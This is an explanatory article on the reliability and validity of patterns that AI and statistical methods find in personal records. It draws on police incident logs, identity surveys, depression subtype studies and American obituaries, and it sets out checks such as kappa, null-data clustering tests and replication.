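# Reliability of AI-discovered patterns across large collections of personal records

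## How models find patterns in personal records, and how a pattern can be false

Hospitals, police forces, newspapers and charities keep written records about individual people, such as patient files, incident logs, obituaries and interview transcripts. A single collection can hold thousands or millions of records, more than any team could read, so researchers use computers to look for patterns. A pattern is any regularity that holds across many records, such as a group of similar patients, an idea that recurs in many obituaries, or a difference between men and women. Older methods count words, while newer ones use a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to read each record and answer questions about it. The resulting pattern may be true of the people in the records, or it may be an artifact, meaning that it comes from the way somebody kept the records or from the method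 used to find it.

The Vulnerability & Policing Futures Research Centre's *Using AI to estimate how often UK police encounter vulnerable people* (2026) claims that about 23% of the incidents UK police deal with show signs of mental ill health. It is a public summary of work by two University of Leeds researchers, who ran a language model over 2,977 incident logs from one police force. They also estimated alcohol dependence at 8%, substance misuse at 5% and homelessness at 3%. Such estimates matter for staffing and for the argument over which calls belong to the health service, and the existing ones are poor. Officers say that between 40% and 75% of their work involves vulnerable people, while analyses of the tick-box fields in police systems give lower figures.

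The 23% is reliable only if control-room operators and officers noted it when a person was mentally unwell, and not when the person was only drunk or upset. The model must also have recognised what they wrote, including abbreviations, and must give roughly the same answer when run again. The logs cover three months in one district of one unnamed force outside the big cities, so that district also has to resemble the rest of the country. The technical paper, *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026), reports that single runs of the model were unstable, and that pooling several runs identified more of every vulnerability than human readers did. The 23% is the figure after human review and a statistical correction.

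### Four methods on six invented logs

Suppose a control room holds many thousands of logs like these six, all invented:

1. Caller's son has stopped his medication and is hearing voices. Officers attended, son calm, left with mother.
2. Male shouting in street, seems confused. No offences. Moved on.
3. Parking dispute. Caller states neighbour is "mental". Advice given.
4. Welfare check, elderly female. No mental health concerns. All in order.
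5. MH. Known to services. Conveyed to hospital.
6. Male detained for theft of vodka. Nothing further.

A careful reader would find mental ill health in the log about the son and in the one that begins "MH", but not in the parking dispute, the welfare check or the theft. The shouting man could be mentally ill, drunk or diabetic, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

The simplest method counts words from a fixed list. If the list contains "mental", "voices", "medication" and "suicidal", the count flags the records about the son, the parking dispute and the welfare check. Only the first is a correct match, and the "MH" log scores zero. Anyone can trace why a record scored as it did, and adding "MH" to the list is quick. Negation is harder to fix. Chen (2026), in *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, used a list that reversed the scores of good and bad words after a "not" but had no such rule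 for words expressing certainty. A speaker who was "never absolutely totally confident" therefore scored as highly certain.

A topic model finds sets of words that people use together, without being given a list. *Integrating topic modeling and word embedding to characterize violent deaths* (Arseniev-Koehler, Cochran and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition, in which a topic is a distribution over words and a document is a distribution over topics. Each topic gives every word a probability, and each log is a mixture of topics in some proportion. The analyst chooses the number of topics. In a common version, the program assigns every word in every log to a topic at random, then repeatedly revises the assignments so that each log draws on few topics and each topic on few words. From thousands of logs it might extract one topic heavy in "known", "services", "conveyed" and "hospital",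 and another heavy in "dispute", "neighbour" and "advice". The program does not name the topics, so a person reads the top words and supplies a label. Arseniev-Koehler and colleagues read the 25 nearest terms for each topic and chose whatever label looked right. "Mental health crisis" would look right for the hospital words, but operators also type "conveyed to hospital" about broken legs, so the label could be wrong for some logs.

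The third method turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that places the text in a space where similar meanings lie close together. *In your own words* (Wang, Saperstein and Pierson, 2026) gives the example that "I like apples" lies nearer to "I like oranges" than to "Trains are fast". A clustering program then groups nearby records. One common program places a chosen number of centres in the space, assigns each record to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its records, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. An analyst who asks for five clusters gets five, whether or not the records fall into groups, so careful researchers also run the program on null data with no groups in it. Records can also lie close together because they are written in a similar style. The "MH" log and the theft log describe unrelated events, but both are clipped, and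 an embedding may place them close together for that reason.

In the fourth method, a language model proposes themes and then codes every record for them. Wang and colleagues used it on survey answers in which 1,004 people in the United States described their race, gender and sexual orientation in their own words. They converted the answers to embeddings and trained a sparse autoencoder for each of the three subjects. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that re-expresses an embedding as a short list of numbers, most of them zero for any one text. The aim is for each number to track one recognisable idea. A language model read the answers that scored highest on each number and described what they had in common. For example, answers about home-cooked family meals and about rice and dumplings led to the theme "mentions cultural food as important to identity". A language model then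 coded every answer for every theme.

The people running the analysis still make choices that shape the result. Wang and colleagues chose 32 themes per subject because asking for 64 produced some new ideas but also many duplicates. On the same answers, a classic topic model produced incoherent word lists and some themes that fitted only one respondent. BERTopic, a program that clusters embeddings, left out a substantial fraction of the answers. TopicGPT, which has a language model propose topics directly, put most answers on race and gender into a few broad topics. Wang and colleagues were evaluating their own method, which did best, and they used one set of short texts, so the ranking may not hold for long case files.

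Relins and Birks skipped the proposal step because they already knew which four vulnerabilities they wanted to find. Their model first quoted up to two passages that might indicate, say, mental ill health, or reported that it had found none. It then graded any quoted evidence: strong if the text discussed mental ill health directly, moderate if illness was the most likely explanation, and weak if there was a better one. This method should work better than the word list on the invented logs. The parking insult has a better explanation than illness, and "MH" is fairly easy to interpret in context. The evidence about the shouting man falls between moderate and weak.

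The model in that study was small, with about 8 billion parameters, because the logs could not leave a secure computer with a single modest graphics card. To teach it the procedure, the researchers had a larger model work through 10,000 examples from Boston police reports. The small model's error rates are therefore weak evidence about the strongest current models, but better evidence about what a police force could run on its own machines.

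### Lives, writers and methods

If the share of logs coded for mental ill health rises from 10% to 15% over a year, more people may have fallen ill. But the police force may instead have told its operators in June to type "MH" whenever it might apply, or the analysts may have changed to a newer model that treats "confused" as a sign of illness. The graph would look the same in all three cases, so a pattern may reflect people's lives, the habits of those who wrote the records, or the method used to analyse them.

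The possible causes would leave different traces. An instruction to operators would produce a jump in June, mostly in logs containing "MH", with little movement before or after. A change of model would show up when the new model was run over last year's logs. Real illness should also appear in hospital admissions.

The police study's results depend heavily on how people wrote the logs. Operators and officers type them in private shorthand while events unfold. Several people add to the same entry, some at length and others hardly at all. The 23% is therefore the share of logs in which somebody recorded an indicator. The man with the vodka may have been severely depressed, but a model cannot recover that if nobody typed it. The statistical correction uses human readings of the same logs as its standard, so it can correct the model's mistakes but not omissions from the logs.

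The wording of a question also shapes the records. Wang and colleagues invited respondents to discuss, for example, "languages or dialects spoken in your family", and languages appeared among the themes for race, though so did themes the question had not suggested, such as immigrant generation. The researchers acknowledge that different wording might have produced different patterns. They also discarded a few themes that described how people wrote rather than their identity, such as one-word answers. Respondents with minority gender identities wrote 72% more than the others, and a longer answer has more room for any theme, so part of a difference in themes between the two groups could come from how much people wrote.

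UVA Research News' *Surprising Pattern Emerges in Reincarnation Reports* (October 2026) described an analysis of 1,678 reports of memories of a previous life, mostly from children. Researchers at the University of Virginia had matched each report to a particular dead person. The median gap between the death and the child's birth was 16 months, and it was about 40% shorter when the death was most unexpected. The researchers tested whether the families' beliefs or grief explained this, and found the association was stronger among families whose religion did not support reincarnation. They have not concluded that reincarnation is real, but Saeedeh Sadeghi, who led the work, argued that patterns across many cases are much harder to explain as exaggeration, fantasy or fabrication.

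That argument holds for mistakes that differ from case to case, since those tend to cancel out, but not for a bias that all the cases share. Every one of these reports entered the collection because somebody had matched a child's words to a death. If people looking for a match recall sudden deaths mainly when they are recent, but reach further back for a grandparent who died in bed, the shorter gap will appear in 1,678 reports as readily as in 50, even if there is no such pattern in the lives themselves.

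### Reliability without validity

A procedure is reliable if it gives the same result when somebody repeats it. It is valid if the result measures what its users say it measures. Repeating a procedure takes little effort, so researchers can be tempted to treat a reliable procedure as a valid one.

Relins and Birks split the longer logs, giving 3,850 segments, and had the model classify each segment five times for each vulnerability, or 77,000 classifications in all. They set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's output, at a level where a clear case should get the same label every time and the label for a borderline case should vary. At temperature zero, the labels would hardly have changed between runs, which would have hidden the variation in the shouting man's label. Pooling the five runs gave a steadier answer, but it was still too high.

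The gap is even wider with a word list because it is perfectly reliable. It will count the parking dispute as mental ill health every time the program runs.

Chen's study shows this on a larger scale, using 85 interviews with four public commentators: the investor Ray Dalio, the fund manager Cathie Wood, the economist Kenneth Rogoff and the geopolitical analyst Peter Zeihan. Chen counted negative words such as "crisis" and emphatic words such as "absolutely" for each month. The two counts rose and fell together for all four speakers, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.93, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Because the speakers are so different, this looks like strong evidence that pessimists speak with certainty. But when Chen had a language model classify all 32,625 sentences in context, Dalio's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.21, two others turned negative, and one disappeared.

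Chen's explanation is that gloomy talk attracts emphatic vocabulary whatever the speaker believes. Chen's formula may also have contributed to the pattern. As printed, it divides the month's total word count by the average length of an interview, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high as a month with one on every word list, which would make any two lists rise and fall together. Hedging words such as "maybe" also correlated with negative words, at 0.80 to 0.88, which fits this explanation. The language model's scores were shares of sentences and did not have this flaw. Switching to them therefore changed both the formula and the way the text was judged, and it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the pattern's collapse. Either way, the original pattern was an artifact, and repeating it on more speakers had only made it more convincing. Chen also confirmed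 the new result with a second language model, which is useful but again tests only whether models agree.

### Precision, recall and kappa

The usual way to test validity is to have trained people code a random subset of the records, the hand-coded sample, and to compare the model's coding with theirs. Suppose a reader and a model each code 100 logs for mental ill health, with this result:

| | Reader: yes | Reader: no | Total |
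|---|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Model: no | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Precision is the share of the model's "yes" codes that are correct when judged against the reader's codes, which is 20 of 30, or 0.67. Recall is the share of true cases that the model found, which is 20 of 25, or 0.80.

The two coders agree on 85 logs, an observed agreement of 0.85. Some of that would happen by luck. If the model assigned its 30 "yes" codes at random, and the reader did the same with 25, both would land on "yes" with probability 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075 and both on "no" with probability 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525, so chance agreement is 0.60. Kappa measures how far the coders got beyond chance, as a fraction of how far they could have got:

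kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when the thing being coded is rare. If 3% of incidents involve homelessness, a model that codes every log "no" agrees with a perfect reader 97% of the time, but its kappa is zero. *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026), a review of how researchers check language models used as measuring instruments, reports that plain percent agreement is still among the most common measures in published work.

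Kappa also doesn't show whether a model overcounts or undercounts. If the 10 and the 5 in the table were swapped, kappa would still be 0.625, but the model would undercount cases instead of overcounting them. The direction of the error matters for a headline percentage. In the table as it stands, the model would report 30% where the reader finds 25%, an overcount like the one in the police study.

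This kind of overcount can be corrected, at least for totals. If the model codes 3,000 of 10,000 logs "yes" and two thirds of those are right, they include 2,000 true cases. If 5 in every 70 of the "no" codes are wrong, the other 7,000 logs contain another 500. The corrected share is therefore 25%, not 30%. This is the simplest version of the correction, and it assumes that the error rates are the same for everyone in the records. If they differ between groups, which researchers call differential error, the comparison between groups will be wrong even if the total is right. The correction also can't identify which 1,000 or so of the "yes" codes are wrong, so it doesn't help with any single log. Relins and Birks found that errors on individual incidents were frequent and unpredictable, and for that reason thought the method poorly suited to operational decisions.

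Wang and colleagues compared their model with human coders on 24 themes, using 100 answers for each, and found a median kappa of 0.65. Kappa was 0.77 for race, 0.67 for sexual orientation and 0.54 for gender. They call 0.65 substantial agreement, which is the conventional term, but for a theme present in about a quarter of the records, it means that model and human disagree on roughly one record in seven.

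The human coders can also be wrong. Desai and colleagues found five papers that did not report how well the human coders agreed with each other, and others that reported only low or moderate agreement. If two trained readers cannot agree about the shouting man, a model's agreement with one of them is weak evidence that the model is right.

### Other ways to check

The practice of validating automatic text analysis is older than language models. In *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) argued that automatic methods do not replace close reading and that each new problem needs its own validation. For example, a word list that works on newspaper editorials may fail on police logs.

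The easiest check is to read a random sample of the records. The sample has to be random because the records that score highest on a theme nearly always look convincing. Reading also shows what the method missed. Wang and colleagues read 100 random answers on each subject and found that their themes did not cover discrimination and racial privilege, which appeared in 5% of the answers about race, or dating, which appeared in 9% of those about sexual orientation. Adding some deliberate near misses, such as the neighbour whom the caller called "mental", helps show whether the method is detecting something merely related to the theme.

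To check a pattern against held-out data, the analyst sets part of the collection aside, finds the pattern in the rest, and then looks for it in the part set aside. The pattern will usually be weaker there if it arose by luck or because somebody adjusted the prompt until the results looked good. This check does not expose a pattern that comes from a habit of the writers, since the same people wrote both parts.

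To check whether a pattern reflects more than how the records were written, the analyst needs facts from outside them. If the police model is right, districts with more coded logs should also have more emergency psychiatric admissions, and the weekly figures should not jump when a new shift supervisor arrives. A similar test is whether the pattern predicts something that played no part in finding it. When Wang and colleagues added their race themes to the standard race categories, they could explain 1.5 times as much of the variation in people's mental health and 1.9 times as much in physical health, after adjusting for the extra variables. This is evidence that the themes pick up something beyond style, but it is weakened by the fact that the same people rated their own health in the same survey, and a low mood could have affected both answers. The researchers call the links with particular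 themes exploratory and do not claim that they are causal.

Few published studies use more than one of these checks. Desai and colleagues went through 2,143 papers from eight leading social science journals and found 27 in which researchers had prompted a language model to measure a social concept. Those papers contained 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers did not try to define the concept. One prompt, for example, asked whether a post was "offensive" without explaining the term. Researchers reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28, usually a comparison with human coding or another accepted measure. One such comparison used 50 posts out of 68,000. If 3% of the posts carried the theme, a sample of that size would contain one or two of them, so the measured recall could only be 0, 0.5 or 1.

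## Depression types found in patient data: testing whether clusters exist

A doctor can diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a 2024 review of brain-imaging research, counts 227 combinations that qualify. Two patients with the same diagnosis may therefore share few symptoms, and a treatment that helps one may not help the other. Many psychiatrists suspect that the diagnosis covers several different illnesses. If it does, patients should fall into groups that a clustering program might find.

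### Four types in 220 patients

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) reported four groups of depressed patients, which they called biotypes, in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*. Each patient's record included a brain scan and a clinician's ratings of 17 symptoms. The study included 1,188 people, some of them healthy volunteers, but the clusters came from 220 patients at two sites. All 220 were depressed at the time and had failed to improve on at least two antidepressants.

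The scans measured activity in 258 brain regions while the patient lay at rest. For every pair of regions, the researchers calculated how closely the two signals rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 connection strengths per patient. They kept only the connections that correlated with at least one symptom, a little under 200. They then used canonical correlation analysis to find weighted sums of the connections and weighted sums of the symptoms that correlated with each other as strongly as possible. This gave each patient two brain scores, both weighted sums of connections. One correlated with loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the other with anxiety and insomnia.

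Each patient had two scores and could be plotted as a point on a flat plot. Hierarchical clustering starts with every patient alone and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until the analyst stops. Drysdale and colleagues stopped at four clusters, each containing 20% to 34% of the patients. Four clusters gave the highest ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them, and each was large enough for further analysis.

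The types looked useful. When the researchers scanned 50 patients again a few weeks later, 90% received the same type. Response to magnetic stimulation of the brain, a treatment for depression that has resisted drugs, also differed by type. Among 124 treated patients, 33 of 40 in type 1 improved by more than a quarter on the symptom scale, against 25 of 41 in type 3, 8 of 27 in type 4 and 4 of 16 in type 2. The researchers urged caution, calling the four types "just one, initial solution". They had not tested whether four clusters described the patients better than a single continuous spread.

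### One bell curve cut in two

Testing whether clusters exist matters because the usual clustering programs return as many clusters as the analyst requests, for brain scans as well as interview answers like those Anthropic collected from 81,000 Claude users.

Suppose 200 people have scores that follow one bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. There is only one group. A program that has to produce two clusters will cut the curve somewhere near the middle, say at exactly zero. The upper half then averages about 0.8 and the lower half about −0.8, a difference of about 1.6. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6, since the cut has removed the other side of the curve. With 100 people in each half, a t-test divides the difference by its standard error:

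t = 1.596 / (0.603 × √(2/100)) ≈ 18.7

Researchers normally call a t value above about 2 significant. But a t-test assumes that the groups existed before anyone looked at the scores. Here the groups were formed from the scores, so a large difference was certain. The same problem arises whenever an analyst uses data to choose what to test, then runs the test on the same data without accounting for that choice.

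### The same procedure on other patients

In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure on 187 Dutch patients and added the missing tests. From more than 37,000 brain connections, they kept the 150 that correlated best with symptoms. The two canonical correlations between these connections and symptoms were 0.99 and 0.97, which looks like an almost perfect link.

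Dinga and colleagues shuffled the symptom ratings, pairing each scan with another patient's symptoms, to see what correlations the procedure would produce if scans and symptoms were unrelated. They repeated every step, including the choice of connections, for 1,999 shuffles. The first correlation was at least as high as the real one in about 64% of them (p = 0.64). The standard formula, which does not account for the choice of connections, gave p < 0.0001 on the same data. When they fitted the weights on nine tenths of the patients and applied them to the remaining tenth, the average correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07. With 150 connections to weight and only 187 patients, the method could fit almost any data.

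Shuffling tests the link between scans and symptoms. To test for clusters, the researchers needed different null data, with the same correlations as the real scores but no groups. They measured how much the two brain scores varied and how strongly they correlated, then used those figures to define a single two-dimensional bell curve, which is densest in the middle and thins out evenly. They drew 187 artificial patients from this curve, ran the same clustering program on them, and recorded how well separated the best clusters were. They repeated this many times to find how much separation to expect when there are no clusters.

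They used two measures of separation. One was the ratio of variation between clusters to variation within them, which Drysdale and colleagues had used to choose four clusters. The other was the silhouette index, which compares each patient's distance from others in the same cluster with their distance from the nearest other cluster. On the real data, both measures favoured three clusters. The null data scored as well or better in 45% of the repetitions on the first measure and 19% on the second, so the three clusters were no better separated than one would expect if the data formed a single continuous cloud.

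Depression may still have types despite this result. A sample of 187 may be too small to reveal overlapping clusters, and the Dutch patients differed from the original ones. A quarter of them had an anxiety disorder without depression, and 30% were not actively depressed when scanned. Dinga and colleagues said that a failed replication on such different patients is hard to interpret, and they did not try to repeat the treatment result. Their stronger point is that the steps that produced the four types can produce similar-looking clusters and very high correlations from data that contain neither.

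In *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression* (Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, 2018), several of the original researchers had already replied to an earlier draft. They split the 220 patients 1,000 times, each time fitting the method to nine tenths of them and checking it on the rest. They agreed that the original method overfits, meaning it fits accidents of the sample. With 20 connections, the median correlation in the held-out patients was 0.557, but it fell towards 0.1 as the number of connections rose to 190. The original study had used a number near the top of that range. A version of the method that penalises large weights raised the median to 0.735, which is probably somewhat high because the researchers chose the settings that did best on the held-out patients.

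In their reply, Grosenick and colleagues make a fair case that brain connections and symptoms are linked in these patients, but they didn't test whether the patients form clusters. They wrote that the four clusters were "not the only solution" and that rating patients on several continuous scales might work better. Dinga and colleagues had recommended much the same, so the two teams disagreed less about the types than about the correlations the types were based on.

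### Testing a difference between clusters

Even when clusters pass a test against null data, researchers usually want to know how they differ, which raises the bell curve problem again. In *Distinct Biotypes of Visual Perception in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 272 depressed patients judge the direction of moving stripes. They derived nine measures from the task, used them to cluster the patients into two types, and reported that the types differed significantly on eight of the nine. Those differences are not evidence for the types, because the clustering used all nine measures.

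In *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, Gao, Bien and Witten (2020) showed that forming the clusters on one set of people and testing the difference on another also fails. In their simulations, they clustered half of a dataset that contained no groups, assigned the other half to the resulting clusters, and tested only that second half. The test still found differences far too often. In the bell curve example, if an analyst finds the cut at zero in one sample and then sorts 200 new people by the same cut, the new halves will again differ by about 1.6, because the new people's own scores determine which side they fall on.

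Gao and colleagues instead changed how the p-value is calculated. An ordinary p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. Their version calculates this probability using only the datasets that would have led the program to the same two clusters. This approach is called selective inference because it accounts for the use of the data to choose the hypothesis.

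The test slides the two clusters towards each other or apart along the line joining their centres, leaving everything else in place. At each distance, it checks whether the clustering program would still return the same two clusters. In one example, the centres were 4 units apart, and the program would return the same clusters at any distance of 2.8 or more. The test therefore compares the observed distance of 4 only with distances of at least 2.8, not with every distance from zero upwards.

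For the bell curve, sliding the halves together by about 0.01 is typically enough to carry somebody across zero, which changes the clusters. The test therefore compares the observed difference of 1.6 only with differences above roughly 1.59, and among those it is unremarkable. This test's p-value is as likely to fall above 0.5 as below it, while the ordinary t-test gives a p-value with more than 40 zeros after the decimal point.

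The basic version of the corrected test requires bell-shaped noise that is independent across measurements and has the same, known variance throughout. Brain connections and symptom ratings are correlated, and nobody knows their true variance. Statisticians are still extending the method to such data, for instance in *Selective Inference for Clustering Under Unknown Covariance* (2026). The test can also miss real differences because it discards some information to make the calculation possible.

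The null hypothesis is that the two clusters have the same true average, so even a significant result would not establish that they are separate types. If patients vary along a continuous scale of anxiety, the upper half is more anxious than the lower half, and a good test should detect that difference whether or not there is a gap between the halves.

### Stability

A cluster that depends on a few particular patients is of little use, so researchers remove some people, repeat the analysis, and check whether the rest stay in the same clusters. They usually measure agreement between the two analyses with the adjusted Rand index. The unadjusted Rand index is the share of all pairs of people that both analyses place in the same cluster or both place in different clusters. The adjusted index corrects this share for chance, using the same formula as kappa.

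The index is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a program splits 200 people into two equal clusters, and on a second run 10 people from each cluster switch to the other. The two runs agree on 81.9% of pairs. Chance would give 50.0%, so the index is (0.819 − 0.500) / (1 − 0.500), or 0.64. A moderate index can therefore mean that 90% of people stayed in the same cluster.

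A stability test has to cover the whole procedure. Drysdale and colleagues resampled patients only after choosing the connections and calculating the brain scores, so their test could not reveal instability in those earlier steps. Dinga and colleagues repeated every step, leaving out one patient at a time. Even this tiny change greatly shifted the symptom weights and moved patients between clusters.

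Instability on this scale is a good reason to reject a set of clusters, but stability is much weaker evidence for them because, as Dinga and colleagues pointed out, an artifact can also be stable. If people's scores form a single bell curve, a program that divides them into two groups will cut near the middle every time, and only people close to the cut will change groups. Similarly, 90% of patients kept their type in a second scan, which is what we would expect if brain scores changed little in a few weeks, whether or not the types exist.

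Recent studies report high stability. *Two subtypes of major depressive disorder are identified from individualized gray matter* (2025) gives an adjusted Rand index of 0.77 between clusterings based on two different brain maps. If the two types were about equal in size, roughly 6% of patients changed type. In *Molecular Mechanisms Explaining Neuroanatomical Subtypes in Major Depressive Disorder* (2025), 86% of patients kept their type when the researchers left out one hospital at a time. This second check is more informative because it tests whether the clusters reflect one hospital's scanner or its choice of patients.

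### How many clusters, and do they return in new people?

Analysts usually choose the number of clusters by trying several and keeping the one with the best score. Some number always scores best, even in data with no real clusters. The two measures that Dinga and colleagues used can't be calculated for a single cluster, so a single group is never one of the options compared.

Cai and colleagues tried between two and ten clusters, chose two, and then ran most of the checks called for in the earlier dispute. Their clusters were better separated than those in both shuffled data and null data with the same correlations. The two-cluster solution was very stable, with an adjusted Rand index above 0.93. But three clusters also outperformed the null data, so the test could not determine the number of clusters.

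The test also could not show that the patients form two groups. The null data came from a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution, so finding stronger clustering in the real data shows only that they have some other shape. One type included 67 patients who did badly on the visual task, and the other included 205 who performed like healthy people. A single lopsided distribution, with most patients close together and a long tail of poor performers, could also produce this result. To rule this out, the null data would need to have the same tail as well as the same correlations.

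The number of depression types found varies from study to study. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes* lists studies that found two, three or four. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024) reported six in 801 patients, and *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* (2026) found three in each of two datasets, using a program that sets the number of types automatically. Together, these results don't show that the same types recur across studies. They may still be compatible, since the researchers measured different things and one can sort the same patients in several ways.

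The most persuasive check is replication on new people. One way to do this is to assign new patients to the existing clusters, as Drysdale and colleagues did. This method gives every patient a type whether or not the clusters are real, so the evidence has to come from something else, such as similar symptoms among patients of the same type. Dinga and colleagues accepted that Drysdale's team had found this similarity, and that it pointed to some real link between brain and symptoms.

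The more demanding test is to cluster the new patients from scratch and compare the results. Cai and colleagues did this with 63 patients at another site and again found a smaller cluster with poor visual performance, with 27% of patients compared with 25% in the first sample. In both samples, these patients also had worse ratings for cognitive problems, which the clustering had not used. The difference was modest (p = 0.03 each time), and a difference in slowed movement found in the first sample did not reappear in the second.

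In *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to separate features of brain activity specific to depression from those that patients share with healthy people. They then clustered 1,590 patients on the depression-specific features and found two types of almost equal size, with 802 and 788 patients. One type had more activity than healthy people in several brain areas, and the other had less in largely the same areas. Dividing a single continuum in the middle would also produce two halves that deviate in opposite directions, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the types are separate clusters.

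They then repeated the analysis on a separate collection of 1,248 patients and again found two types, which differed mainly in the same brain networks. But type 1 had raised activity in the middle occipital area, at the back of the brain, and in parts of the temporal lobe in the first collection, and reduced activity in the middle occipital and temporal areas in the second. Finding two clusters both times is weak evidence that the types exist if the clusters have changed.

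Even if clusters matched exactly across two samples, they could still be slices of a bell curve, because cutting the curve works equally well on new people. Replication rules out a chance pattern in one sample, but it can't distinguish types from a continuum that exists in every sample or from an artifact of how both samples were measured. *Identifying transdiagnostic neurobiomarkers for precision major psychiatric disorders via machine learning*, a December 2025 review, concluded that most brain-imaging signatures of psychiatric subtypes fail to replicate at all.

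### Useful divisions of a continuum

According to the same review, a clustering is valid if it serves the purpose of the study. On this view, the types need not be natural kinds, which are groups that exist regardless of where anyone draws the line, as chemical elements do. High blood pressure is not a natural kind, because blood pressure varies continuously. Doctors set a threshold because they have to decide whom to treat, and they can move it as evidence accumulates. Four types of depression could be useful in the same way, even if patients vary continuously rather than falling into separate groups.

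This defence is reasonable, but it means the researchers have to show that the labels improve decisions, rather than that there are gaps between the types. The obvious comparison is with the continuous scores from which the labels came. Dinga and colleagues pointed out that two almost identical patients on either side of a boundary could receive predicted chances of recovery of 80% and 20%. If the true chance changes gradually, the scores will predict it better than the labels.

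Drysdale and colleagues found some evidence that the types help predict treatment response. They predicted who would respond to magnetic stimulation with 78.3% accuracy from brain connections alone and 89.6% when they added the patient's type, and accuracy was similarly high in 30 new patients. But the connections they used were those that best separated patients who responded from those who didn't, not the two brain scores that had defined the types. It therefore remains unclear whether dividing the scores into four types predicts response any better than using the scores themselves.

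A label meant to guide treatment also has to predict which treatment a patient should have, not just who will get better. All 124 patients in the stimulation analysis received stimulation, so type 1 may contain people who would have improved on anything. Zheng and colleagues' results raise the same doubt. Their type 1 responded better to both antidepressants and magnetic stimulation, so the type gives a doctor no reason to choose one over the other. Patients of that type had been ill for less time, and in a separate group of patients, shorter illness was associated with greater improvement. A doctor can find out the length of illness by asking, without a brain scan. To show that the types help, researchers would need to randomise patients of each type between treatments and find that the better treatment depends on the type, after allowing for what the doctor already knows.

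## Personal values in 38 million American obituaries

The clustering studies ran data from hundreds or thousands of patients through many statistical steps, any of which could produce an artifact. Counting words is much simpler, and researchers can do it on a far larger scale. In *An exploration of basic human values in 38 million obituaries*, Markowitz, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2025) counted words linked to personal values in 38,245,928 American obituaries, which total about 6.7 billion words. They asked which values families mention when they sum up a life, whether those values shift after a national crisis, and whether they differ between obituaries for men and women.

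The obituaries averaged 175 words and appeared between 1998 and 2024 on Legacy.com, which by one estimate carries notices for about 70% of Americans who die. The data did not include sex, so the researchers used a program that guesses it from first names, and they left out anyone whose name was ambiguous. They knew the ages of only 11.7 million people. Nobody appears to have published a critique of the study. Outsiders can't easily repeat it because the agreement with Legacy.com bars the researchers from publishing the texts.

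### Ten lists of words

The researchers counted words from fixed lists, using a program called Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count rather than a language model. The program reports the matches as a percentage of all the words in a text. For example, "We will remember her fondly" has five words, one of them positive, so it scores 20% for positive emotion.

The lists came from the Personal Values Dictionary, which sorts 1,068 words into the ten values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. Benevolence means care for people you know, and universalism means care for all people and for nature. Tradition covers customs and religion, security covers safety and stability, and conformity means holding back from acts that would upset people or break social rules. The other five are achievement, power, hedonism (pleasure), stimulation (variety and excitement) and self-direction (independent thought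 and action).

Tradition words appeared in 80% of the obituaries and benevolence words in 76%. Universalism followed at 36%, self-direction at 30% and hedonism at 28%, and the other five values each appeared in fewer than a quarter. Between 1998 and 2024, benevolence words became less common, while words for the other nine values became more common. The researchers concluded that Americans are mostly remembered for tradition and benevolence.

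### How length affects the percentages

An obituary counted towards the 80% if it contained a single tradition word. That is a low bar for a text of 175 words. Suppose 1 word in 100 is on a list, and that list words fall at random. The probability that a text of n words contains at least one is:

P = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

This gives 0.83 for 175 words and 0.63 for 100 words, even though both texts use list words at the same rate. If every obituary were 175 words long, fewer than two tradition words per obituary would be enough to produce the 80%.

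The ranking also depends on how common the listed words are in ordinary English. The self-direction list is the longest, with 140 words, but only 30% of obituaries contained one of them. The benevolence list has 95 words, including "love" and "family", which are hard to avoid in any obituary. Judging whether 76% is high for benevolence would require the same figure for other texts about people of the same length, such as retirement notices.

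Longer obituaries might also explain why nine of the ten values became more common over the years, but the researchers do not report how the average length changed. Length is easier to rule out as the source of the differences between men and women. Men's obituaries were about 8 words longer on average. If 1 word in 100 is on a value's word list, those extra words would raise the share of obituaries containing a listed word by little more than a percentage point. The extra length would also raise men's share for every value, but women scored higher on some.

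The researchers used the percentage of words instead when they compared periods, which removes this problem but introduces another. Most obituaries have fixed parts, such as the funeral arrangements and the names of relatives. If these parts contain two words from a value's word list, those words make up 3.3% of a 60-word notice and 0.7% of a 300-word life story. An increase in short notices would therefore look like a rise in whatever values the fixed parts match.

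### Do the words measure values?

In *Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary*, Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues collected candidate words for the lists from questionnaires about values, a map of value words and their synonyms, and the 20,000 most common words on the web. At least two experts assigned each word to one value or rejected it, which left 2,570 words. The researchers then kept the words that tended to occur with others on the same list in at least two of four collections of blogs, essays and fiction. The lists are therefore reliable in the sense that their words go together in ordinary writing.

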